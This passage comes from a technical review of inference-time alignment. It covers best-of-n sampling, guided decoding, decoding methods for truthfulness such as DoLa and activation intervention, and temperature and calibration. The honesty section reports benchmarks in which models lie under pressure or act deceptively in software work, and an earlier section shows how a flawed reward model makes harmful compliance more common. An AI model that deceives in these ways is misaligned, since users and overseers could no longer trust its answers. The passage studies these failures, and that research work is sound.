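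The fixed model supplies the knowledge and the fluent text, and it must give a good answer enough probability for the guide to find it. ARGS, for instance, can't choose a refusing token that isn't among the model's ten most likely tokens. But the preference for one answer over another comes from the guide, so the model goes back to its original behaviour if an operator switches the guide off.

Keeping the guide separate has advantages. Mudgal and colleagues moved their prefix scorer to a different base model without retraining it, and it still worked about as well as choosing the best of several complete answers. An operator can also adjust the strength of the guidance for each request, which fixed weights alone don't allow.

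Training can also move the behaviour from the decoder into the main model's weights. Berdoz and colleagues started with a tenth of the original preference data, then used their decoder's answers as the preferred examples in further rounds of DPO. The retrained model came close to one trained on all the data, without needing the special decoder.

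## What does choosing the best of several answers achieve?

Choosing the answer that a reward model scores highest out of several raises that score about as much as any method could for the same departure from the original model. Whether the answers really improve depends on how accurate the reward model is and how often the original model produces a good answer. Training can also build the effect into the weights, though the trained model doesn't always reproduce it at every sampling temperature.

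The method, best-of-n, is the simplest form of guided decoding:

1. The model answers the same prompt n times, independently.
2. A reward model scores each complete answer.
3. The program returns the answer with the highest score.

The operator has to generate n answers to use one, but the model's weights stay the same, and when preferences change, only the reward model needs an update, as *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out.

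### Win rate and KL divergence

Suppose the reward model compares the chosen answer with one ordinary answer from the same model. That makes n + 1 draws in all, and each is equally likely to be the best. If there are no ties, the chosen answer wins with probability

n / (n + 1)

For the KL divergence, let u be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. Best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by n uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n draws could produce it and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Among the chosen answers, ln u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence from the original model is

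ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a win rate of 94% and a divergence of 1.84 nats. The win rate is based on the reward model's own scores, so people may not choose the answer that often.

Many papers treated the KL formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is only an upper bound, as is n/(n + 1) for the win rate. Both formulas assume that the model never gives the same answer twice. In the paper's simplest counterexample, a model has only two possible answers, which are equally likely. Best-of-n can at most double the better answer's probability, from 0.5 to 1, so the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The ordinary answer is also the better one half the time, and a tie counts as half a win, so the win rate can't exceed 0.75.

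| n | Win rate, formula | KL, formula | Win rate, two equally likely answers | KL, two equally likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 62.5% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 71.9% | 0.46 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 75.0% | 0.69 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 3.62 | 75.0% | 0.69 |

The formulas are accurate when each answer is unlikely. If no answer has a probability above δ, the KL formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ and the win-rate formula by at most (n − 1)δ/2. For n = 16 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the KL error is below 0.0005 nats.

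Long answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. When Beirami and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the KL formula was already far off at around n = 20. The same should happen with prompts that nearly always get the same stock refusal, because the reward model is scoring nearly identical answers.

### Why the trade-off is nearly the best possible

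The win rate is the average of u over the answers a method returns. By the same reasoning as for the KL-regularised optimum, the highest win rate for a given divergence comes from multiplying each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(u/β). For best-of-n, the factor is proportional to uⁿ⁻¹ instead. Both factors depend only on an answer's rank and are larger for higher-ranked answers.

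When every answer is individually unlikely, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and best-of-n can be compared directly with the best possible win rate at the same divergence. At 1.84 nats, the best possible win rate is 94.13%, and best-of-16 reaches 94.12%. The gap is larger for n = 2, where the best possible win rate is 67.6% and best-of-2 reaches 66.7%.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) describes best-of-n as essentially equivalent to preference training with a rescaled reward. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the rescaled reward is ln u, and that best-of-n is the optimum for it with β = 1/(n − 1), apart from a correction for repeated answers. This reward falls steeply among the worst answers and is nearly flat among the best, so best-of-n works mostly by avoiding bad answers.

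Best-of-n can give a good trade-off between reward and divergence even when some answers are likely. In the earlier example with three possible answers, the exact target at β = 1 has an average reward of 1.06 and a divergence of 0.30 nats. Best-of-3 has almost the same average reward, with a divergence of 0.32 nats.

Best-of-n uses more computing time than redrawing until an answer passes a fixed score, a method Beirami and colleagues compare it with. At 1.84 nats, redrawing wins 92.0% of comparisons and needs about six draws on average, while best-of-n wins 94.1% and needs 16.

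### Rare answers and wrong scores

Best-of-n can't return an answer the model never produces, and it multiplies the probability of any answer by at most n. If a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.001, best-of-16 refuses at most 1.6% of the time, even with a perfect reward model. Refusing half the time would take 693 draws.

Drawing several answers also raises the chance that at least one is bad. This helps testers find rare failures, but with best-of-n sampling the user receives the bad answer if the reward model scores it highest. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 97% of the time. If the reward model scores refusals higher, best-of-16 complies only when all 16 draws comply, which practically never happens. If it wrongly scores compliance higher, one compliant draw is enough, and the compliance rate rises from 3% to 39%.

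Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this in general. They measure regret, the difference in true quality between the answers of an ideal method and those that best-of-n returns. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, regret is at most

R C / n + ε √n

R is the highest possible reward, and ε is the reward model's typical error on the original model's answers. C measures coverage, and is larger when the original model produces the ideal answers more rarely. If there is a single ideal answer, which the original model produces with probability p, C is 1/p.

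More draws make it more likely that the candidates include a good answer, which shrinks the first term. They also include more of the rare answers that the reward model may misjudge, which increases the second term. Huang and colleagues prove that regret does grow with √n in some cases. The best n is therefore finite, but it depends on C and ε, which vary from prompt to prompt and which an operator usually doesn't know.

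With a well-chosen n, best-of-n comes close to the limit for any method if the original model gives reasonable probability to every answer that the ideal method might return. Under the weaker condition that coverage is good only on average, worst-case regret shrinks as ε^(2/3) instead of ε, where ε is the reward model's error, so reducing that error a thousandfold would reduce regret only a hundredfold.

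### Two ways to limit the damage

Huang and colleagues' remedy, inference-time pessimism, multiplies the probability of each answer y by

max(0, (r(y) − λ) / β)

where r(y) is the reward model's score and λ makes the multipliers average to 1. The program estimates λ from a batch of answers, then goes through the candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. It returns the first one it accepts. The setting β limits how much any answer's probability can grow, however many answers the program draws. In best-of-n the limit is n itself, so spending more on computing also means trusting the reward model more.

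The researchers tested both methods on Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with 8,192 candidates per problem. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the model's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | School mathematics, best-of-n | School mathematics, pessimism | Advanced mathematics, best-of-n | Advanced mathematics, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
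| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| Armo-RM (7B) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

Best-of-n did worse than ordinary sampling only with OASST, the weakest reward model. Accuracy fell in school mathematics and also dropped by 5.6% on MMLU questions in mathematics and chemistry, though the margin of error there was almost as large. OASST's result in school mathematics is the only clear difference between the methods in the table, where the margins of error are about one point for school mathematics and four for advanced. The comparison favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but fixed n at a very high value. However, their theory predicts that best-of-n will do well on problems like these, whose answers are simply right or wrong.

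Soft best-of-n is a simpler remedy, which Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse. It draws n answers but picks one at random, choosing answer i with probability

exp(rᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / τ)

This is softmax applied to whole answers. As τ approaches zero it becomes best-of-n, and at very high τ it is the same as drawing a single answer. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL divergence from the original model is at most

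ln [ n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−R/τ)) ]

which never exceeds R/τ, whatever n is.

The table shows all these methods applied to the model that refuses 97% of the time. The reward model scores one kind of answer 1 and the other 0, and τ and β are both 0.5.

| Method | Compliance if refusals score 1 | Compliance if compliant answers score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | 3% | 3% |
| Best-of-16 | Practically 0% | 39% |
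| Soft best-of-16 | 0.4% | 14% |
| Pessimism, many draws | 0% | 9% |

With unlimited draws, the 39% would rise to 100%, but the 14% only to 19%. The drawback of soft selection is that it sometimes passes over the better answer when the reward model is right. Pessimism looks best here, but τ and β aren't on the same scale, and a β of 0.1 would raise pessimism's 9% to 32%.

Aminian and colleagues reach the same conclusion about when to use soft selection. The upper limit on regret is lower for plain best-of-n when the reward model is accurate, but can be lower for soft selection when the reward model is flawed and τ is well chosen. This compares the limits rather than the regrets themselves, but the results of their experiment with OLMo-2 1B are consistent with it. They used prompts designed to expose unsafe behaviour and had another language model judge the true quality of the answers. With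 a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline.

### Copying the selection into the weights

Distillation trains a model so that a single answer from it resembles the result of best-of-n. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) found that the obvious method, fine-tuning on the selected answers, gave a poor trade-off between reward and divergence. Sessa and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, combine this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own answers and receives a reward based on their rank.

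Best-of-n distillation can avoid drawing large batches by working in rounds. Choosing the better of two answers from a model that already matches best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4, so ten rounds of best-of-2 distillation would in principle match best-of-1,024. J-BOND, a practical version of the method, compares each new answer with two from a slowly updated copy of the model. An answer worse than both gets a reward of −ln 16, and any other gets zero. A median answer (u = 0.5) is worse than both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −ln 2, which equals ln u.

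On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a higher reward for the same divergence than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did at any of four settings. Google used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1 and several related models, so at least some released models have this kind of selection trained into their weights.

Repeating the process can also train the reward model's mistakes into the language model. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei et al., 2024) proves that repeated best-of-n, when nothing keeps the model near its starting point, converges to a model that no other can beat more than half the time. The reward model decides those comparisons, so the quality of the final model depends on the reward model's scores. The paper also introduces WIND, a distillation method that needs less computation. After three rounds on Llama 3 8B, WIND did slightly better than a version of J-BOND, scoring 77.2% against 76.1% in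 school mathematics and 8.20 against 7.78 out of 10 in conversation.

### Does the copied behaviour survive a change of temperature?

If distillation worked perfectly, nobody could tell a distilled model's answers at temperature 1 from answers selected by best-of-n. The same behaviour can therefore come from either the weights or decoding, and asking which one produced it makes sense only for a particular system. In both cases, the preference for certain answers originally came from the reward model. The two systems can still behave differently when someone changes the settings, because only best-of-n selects again at every temperature.

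Amini and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. They compared best-of-100 with four kinds of trained model at temperatures from 0.25 to 1, and scored the summaries with a larger, separate reward model. Best-of-100 had the highest average reward at every temperature, though the average fell for every method as the temperature rose. Their own distilled model, vBoN, came closest to best-of-100. It clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and roughly matched it at 0.75 and 1.

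Models trained with DPO or with BoNBoN, Gui and colleagues' distillation method, were competitive only at the two lower temperatures. At the higher temperatures, their average reward fell close to or below that of the model before preference training. Gui and colleagues report high win rates for BoNBoN in their own experiments, so the result may depend on the task or on Amini and colleagues' setup.

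The drop at temperature 1 is the most informative result, because a distilled model's probabilities are supposed to match best-of-n at that temperature. BoNBoN's low score there means its weights had not fully learned the selection, and its good results at 0.25 and 0.5 depended partly on the low temperature suppressing unlikely tokens. These experiments measured summary quality. Whether a distilled refusal would weaken in the same way is untested, but a developer could check by sampling the distilled model at temperature 1 and at its shipped temperature.

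## Is truthfulness improved by changing the decoding?

Changing the decoding does little to make aligned models more truthful. Temperature has small effects that differ from model to model. Two well-known methods, DoLa and inference-time intervention, brought large gains on older models but none in a controlled test on a newer one. There is too little evidence to tell whether decoding affects honesty.

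### Temperature and fabricated answers

Operators who want factual answers often set the temperature to zero. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested whether this helps, using 35 open models that answered questions about long documents. A program generated the documents from a database of known facts, so it could check the answers without a judge model. Some questions were about things that appear nowhere in the documents, and any specific answer to them counted as fabrication. Each model ran eight times at each of the temperatures 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.

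T = 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. In 53% of the combinations, however, one of the three higher temperatures gave the least fabrication, and Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. That conclusion is too strong, because one of the three would come out best about 75% of the time if temperature made no difference. T = 0 therefore gave the least fabrication more often than expected by chance, though in fewer than half of the combinations.

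The differences were also small. Overall accuracy rarely varied by more than 3 percentage points between a model's best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart. Llama 3.1 70B fabricated 53.0% of the time at its most accurate setting and 49.5% of the time at the setting that minimized fabrication. GLM 4.5 Air found facts in the documents about as reliably as Llama 3.1 70B did, but its lowest fabrication rate was 3.4%. Differences this large between models must come mostly from the weights.

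Greedy decoding also left more answers unfinished on long documents. With 128,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14.1% of its answers at T = 0, usually because it was repeating itself, compared with 2.1% at T = 1.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, found even smaller effects when models answered from memory. Each of their 1,094 questions has at least two answers that reliable sources support, such as two reported birth dates for Mother Teresa, and a model gets full credit only if it gives all of them. Between T = 0 and T = 1, the share of fully correct answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points in each of four models. In GPT-OSS-120B it changed by 0.18 points, while raising the model's reasoning effort increased it by 12.9 points. These are averages, so answers to individual questions may have changed in both directions, as refusals do.

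A simple example shows why the average moves so little. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.97 and another 0.03, and each is right that often on similar questions. Greedy decoding is then right 97% of the time, and sampling at T = 1 is right 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). With equally well-calibrated probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the figures are 60% and 52%. But if the likelier answer is a popular misconception, greedy decoding always repeats it, while sampling sometimes gives the correct answer.

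### Contrasting late layers with early ones

Misconceptions are the subject of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that many people would get wrong. Most methods for making decoding more truthful use it as their main test. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, started from the observation that a model's predictions for names and dates often keep changing until the last few layers, while its predictions for easy words settle earlier. Their decoder favours tokens whose probability rises late:

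1. It converts the activations of several earlier layers into token probabilities, using the same final step that the model applies to its last layer.
2. It picks the earlier layer M whose probabilities differ most from those of the final layer N.
3. It discards every token with less than a tenth of the top token's final-layer probability, as min-p does.
4. It gives each remaining token v the score F(v) below and applies softmax to the scores.

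F(v) = ln [ q_N(v) / q_M(v) ]

Here q_N and q_M are the probabilities from the final layer and the earlier layer. Suppose the question is about the capital of Washington State, and the final layer gives "Seattle" 0.5 and "Olympia" 0.4. If the earlier layer gave them 0.5 and 0.1, the ratios of final to earlier probability are 1 and 4. DoLa then gives Olympia, the right answer, a probability of 0.8, while ordinary greedy decoding would have picked Seattle.

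DoLa uses only the model's own weights, unlike the guided decoders that use a second model's training. It needs a few labelled examples to choose which range of layers to search, and it increases decoding time by 1% to 8%. It raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points on four base models from the original LLaMA family.

| Model | True and informative, before → with DoLa | True | Informative |
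|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26.9% → 40.8% | 30.4% → 42.1% | 96.3% → 98.3% |
| LLaMA 13B | 32.4% → 44.6% | 38.8% → 48.8% | 93.6% → 94.9% |
| LLaMA 33B | 31.7% → 49.1% | 62.5% → 56.4% | 69.0% → 92.4% |
| LLaMA 65B | 34.8% → 49.2% | 50.2% → 54.3% | 84.5% → 94.7% |

The largest gain, 17 points in the 33B model, came even though the share of true answers fell. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as true but uninformative, and DoLa cut that reply from 38.1% of the model's answers to 8.2%. Among informative answers, the true share rose from 46% to 53%, which is a real improvement but much smaller than the overall gain.

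Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, use the model's attention patterns to choose the layer, and often get better scores than DoLa. They tested mostly base models and used only multiple-choice benchmarks. On these benchmarks the method scores ready-made answers, so the gains may not carry over to text the model writes itself.

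### Shifting the activations

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, change the network's activations and leave the token-picking rule alone. The attention part of each layer consists of separate units called heads. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and picked the 48 heads whose probes worked best. While the model writes, the program changes the output of each of these heads at every token:

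new head output = old head output + α σ θ

The vector θ points from the average output for false answers to the average output for true ones, σ is the typical spread of outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength. On TruthfulQA, the intervention raised the share of true and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned LLaMA, and from 51.5% to 74.0% in Vicuna, a similar model. In the base LLaMA 7B, it raised the share from 30.5% to 43.5%, but putting example questions and answers in the prompt instead raised it to 49.5%.

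The method works with any decoding procedure. Because the added vector is the same at every token, a developer can also add it to the model's bias terms, which are part of the weights. The model would then give the same answers without a special program, much as distillation builds best-of-n into the weights.

### Do the gains survive on newer models?

Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested 15 methods on five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, four of them aligned. The benchmarks were TruthfulQA, HaluEval QA (a test of made-up answers) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). Not every model ran with every method, and the most complete results are for the aligned Llama 3 8B. Six controls checked whether an apparent gain was real:

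1. The main trained method learned from data that contained no TruthfulQA questions.
2. More than one judge model scored the answers.
3. Simple changes to temperature and top-p served as baselines.
4. Separate analyses looked at answer length and at replies such as "I have no comment".
5. Confidence intervals showed how much of a difference could be due to the choice of questions.
6. Repeated runs showed how much scores varied without any change of method.

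The table shows the change in the share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA, compared with greedy decoding on the same questions. Greedy decoding scored 61.1% on all 817 questions. TRACE-LD is a small trained network that adjusts the model's logits. Contrastive decoding favours tokens to which a strong model assigns a higher probability than a weaker model does.

| Method on Llama 3 8B | Questions | Change in points |
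|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 817 | +1.0 |
| Top-p at 0.5 | 100 | +2.0 |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 200 | −1.0 |
| Inference-time intervention, best of four strengths | 100 | −2.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 100 | −2.0 |
| TRACE-LD | 817 | −2.0 |
| Self-critique | 817 | +3.1 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 200 | +12.0 |

None of the methods that adjust logits or activations beat a small change in temperature. But the tests of DoLa and inference-time intervention are too small to show that either does harm. On 200 questions, TRACE-LD's 95% interval ran from −9 to +10 points. If DoLa's interval is about as wide, its result rules out another gain of 12 to 17 points but not a gain of 5. Sun also had to reimplement both methods, and tried inference-time intervention at strengths of up to 5, while Li and colleagues had settled on 15.

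Sun suggests that alignment training may already have captured most of what such adjustments can achieve. The experiments don't test this, and DoLa's original results suggest another reason. Part of DoLa's gain on the larger LLaMA models came from replacing "I have no comment" with an answer. In one of Sun's runs, Llama 3 8B gave that reply to only 7.5% of questions under greedy decoding, so there was less to gain from replacing it. Increasing the strength of contrastive decoding cut the share of informative answers from 76% to 42% without making answers steadily more truthful, so it mostly made the model more cautious.

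An earlier version of TRACE-LD, the trained adjustment, gained 7.5 points, but 27% of the test questions were in its training data. The version trained on clean data lost 2.0 points. Sun warns against attributing the whole difference to the overlap, because other settings also changed and a simpler version of the network did slightly worse with overlapping data. TRACE-LD changed about 15% of the tokens, half of them function words, and spread the changes evenly through the answers, so it doesn't seem to have targeted factual errors.

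### When the judge changes

In self-critique, the model writes an answer and then revises it. In chain-of-thought prompting, it reasons before answering. Both methods change only the text the model continues from, not the weights or the token-picking rule, yet they produced the largest gains. To check whether the gain from self-critique would hold, Sun had two more judges score the stored answers.

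| Judge | Greedy score | TRACE-LD | Self-critique | Longer revisions only | Shorter revisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61% | −2.0 | +3.1 | +7.1 | −1.0 |
| Qwen-235B | 51% | −1.5 | +2.7 | +4.2 | +1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39% | −2.3 | −3.9 | −7.4 | 0.0 |

Changing the judge moved the greedy decoding score by up to 22 points, more than any decoding method did. TRACE-LD showed no detectable gain under any judge, while self-critique raised the score under two judges and lowered it under the third. Almost all of the disagreement was over revisions longer than the original answer.

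The first answer was limited to 128 tokens and the revision to 256. As a result, 595 of the 817 first answers stopped in the middle of a sentence, compared with 99 of the revisions. Some judges may have scored the revisions higher because they were complete, while a stricter judge found more false claims in the extra text. Nobody labelled the answers by hand, so it is unclear which judges are right.

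The chain-of-thought gain is larger and doesn't seem to depend on length. A version limited to short answers gained 14 points, even though its answers were less than half as long as the greedy ones. The prompt also raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA by 5.6 points. However, only the original judge scored the TruthfulQA answers, and another judge can't score them now because the texts are lost. The aligned Qwen 2.5 7B also did no better on TruthfulQA with the prompt (75.5%) than without it (76.1%).

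The clearest gains in truthfulness from decoding therefore still come from methods that use another model's trained weights, such as proxy-tuning, or that retrain part of the model, as the experiments with a new final layer did.

### Honesty under sampling

All these tests measure truthfulness. Few experiments test honesty while also varying the sampling.

Li and colleagues compared a model's answers with its internal state, but used only greedy decoding. In LLaMA 7B, their probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate at recognising true answers than the model was at producing them. They take this as a sign that the model represents more truth than it expresses. The gap probably overstates how much more, because recognising a true answer is easier than producing one, and the probes were trained on labelled examples.

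In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a model's answers in a neutral setting as a proxy for its beliefs, then pressure it to lie and check whether it contradicts those answers. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples, and *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* lists six kinds of pressure, including requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods.

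Sampling can distort this kind of test because the decoder also produces the model's stated belief. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question in 80% of samples, with or without pressure. One sample of its belief and one of its statement under pressure would disagree 32% of the time, even though the pressure had no effect. Greedy decoding would remove these false alarms but also hide any lies that appear in only a minority of samples. Sampling each answer many times would distinguish lies from random disagreement.

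Average rates of deception seem fairly stable across temperatures. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which studies deception on harmless prompts, reports that its scores for OpenAI models stayed about the same at temperatures from 0 to 1. Individual answers can still change from sample to sample. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), models recommended either an honest or a deceptive action five times per scenario at temperature 1. When the first recommendation was deceptive, later ones were often honest, but honest first recommendations seldom changed.

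The paper concludes that deceptive answers are fragile, but the same pattern would appear if deception were simply less common. If a model recommended honesty in 80% of samples on every scenario, a deceptive first answer would be followed by honest ones 80% of the time, and an honest first answer by deceptive ones only 20%. The experiment also measures what a model recommends, not whether it misreports its own beliefs.

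Other tests use only one setting per model. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tests for deception in software work, sets the temperature to 0 where a provider allows it and otherwise keeps the default, so the settings can differ between models. On one of its two task types, GPT-5.5 was deceptive in 44.2% of 120 answers and Claude Opus 4.8 in none. Temperature alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Even if the answers were independent, zero out of 120 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.5% at the setting tested.

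## Is calibration lost in training or hidden by the temperature?

Calibration is partly lost in training and partly hidden by the temperature. Dividing an aligned model's logits by a single temperature fitted to one kind of question usually removes about half or more of its calibration error on that kind of question, so the weights must still separate likely answers from doubtful ones. But the best temperature differs from task to task, whereas base models are often well calibrated on many tasks at T = 1.

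### Measuring the error

Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. The table shows results for a hypothetical model that answers 1,000 questions.

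| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.075 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.13, so this model's confidence is too high by 13 percentage points on average.

A model can have a low ECE without its confidence being useful. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has an ECE of zero. When they trained a model only to minimise calibration error, it drifted towards random guessing. AUROC measures how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, which ECE does not.

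### Three kinds of confidence

A program can measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, it compares the probabilities of the option letters, and for a longer answer it can average the probabilities of the tokens. Temperature changes these probabilities directly.

A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "80%". Temperature changes the chance of sampling "80" instead of "70", but it doesn't rescale the number itself.

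The third kind is agreement, the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. Greedy decoding makes agreement almost perfect, even when the model's probability is spread over several answers. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2 at T = 1, the first should make up 94% of repeated answers at T = 0.5 and 67% at T = 2. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which studies models that grade other models' answers, reports that calibration error was highest at T = 0 and, for most models, lowest at T = 0.7.

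In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) measured how temperature affects agreement and stated confidence in an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events. They drew ten forecasts per question for 296 questions at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2. Agreement among a question's forecasts fell from 66% to 30% as the temperature rose, but stated confidence stayed near 50% and accuracy near 37% up to about T = 1.6. The model was overconfident by about the same amount whether its forecasts mostly agreed or mostly didn't. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that scores for stated confidence were stable across three models, three datasets and three temperatures.

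### One temperature for three tests

The idea that training only hides calibration goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic's base models of the time were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly miscalibrated. Dividing the logits by the same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed this on three different tests.

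A two-option example shows how the repair works. Suppose a model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.99 but is right only 80% of the time. The logit gap behind 0.99 is ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.60, and the gap that would give 0.80 is ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39. The temperature that turns one into the other is

T = 4.60 / 1.39 = 3.3

Real models can need corrections this large. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports a fitted temperature of 3.3 for Google's Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions about latitude.

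Rescaling leaves the order of the options unchanged, so the greedy answer and its accuracy stay the same. An operator can use T = 3.3 to compute the confidence and still decode greedily. Sampling at T = 3.3 would lower accuracy to 68%, because the model would pick its second-ranked option 20% of the time.

Changing the temperature can repair only some calibration errors. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested how closely models' outputs fit a target distribution. No sampling temperature from 0.5 to 5 matched fine-tuning on both fit and validity, because temperature can't make a low-ranked token more likely than a higher-ranked one.

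A low ECE after the temperature is corrected doesn't prove that the weights kept information about which answers are doubtful. If the model in the example gave 0.99 on every question, T = 3.3 would turn this into 0.80 on every question. The ECE would be zero, but the confidence would be no guide to which answers to doubt. Kadavath and colleagues' calibration curves are better evidence that the information survived, because after the correction, answers with higher confidence were also right more often. A single temperature applied to every question can't create such differences in confidence, so they must come from the weights.

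Some models come closer to having lost their calibration. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) used a benchmark of scientific questions and had models judge whether an answer was true. Most put their probability heavily on either "true" or "false", and the paper argues that a higher temperature can't repair a distribution that has already collapsed.

### Where one temperature fails

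Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that a single temperature works poorly for language because only a few tokens in an answer carry facts. A temperature fitted to all the tokens mostly reflects the ones that don't. Their method, ATS, adds one small trained layer that uses the model's final activations to predict a separate temperature for each token. In training, the layer learns to preserve confidence where the model's top token matches a reference answer and to even out the probabilities where it doesn't.

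The team fitted both ATS and the single temperature on general instructions, then measured the ECE of Llama-2-7B-Chat on three other tests.

| Test | No correction | One temperature | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

Each token still gets only one temperature, so ATS never changes the order of the candidates. The activations therefore held information about where the model was overconfident that the output probabilities didn't show when scaled by one temperature for all tokens. On TriviaQA, though, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did almost as well with one temperature for all tokens as with ATS (scores of 0.065 and 0.061).

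Xiao and colleagues change the weights instead. They attribute poor calibration to "preference collapse", in which a model gives the preferred answer in a training pair a higher probability than the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer one answer, the model may learn to give it 95% of the probability. This overconfidence then carries over to options A to D on exam questions. Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the aligned model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the ordinary loss, −ln p(correct option).

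On Tulu, a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, ECE was 0.195 with no correction, 0.113 with a single temperature and 0.024 after this fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also beat a single temperature on the other three models. But on questions from a source not used in training, the single temperature did slightly better on two of the four models.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that a model can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy only up to some threshold of accuracy. A stronger version of their training raised the Llama model's accuracy from 62% to 83%, but the model's ECE was 0.090. They interpret this as crossing the threshold. The threshold depends on the best achievable perfectly calibrated model, which nobody can measure directly.

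Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tried to train a model that stays calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. Their method, CALM, gives each token v in the vocabulary its own temperature τᵥ and offset lᵥ:

p(v) ∝ exp(zᵥ / τᵥ + lᵥ)

Training then works on two levels. The inner level adjusts the model's weights to predict the correct answers under these settings. The outer level adjusts the settings to raise the entropy of the predictions on held-out examples, which counters overconfidence without needing the correct answers to those examples.

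The table gives ECE on multiple-choice questions. The temperature in the third column and CALM in the last column come from general instruction data, while the temperature in the fourth column comes from questions like those in the test.

| Model | No correction | One temperature, general data | One temperature, similar questions | CALM, general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 |
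| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 |

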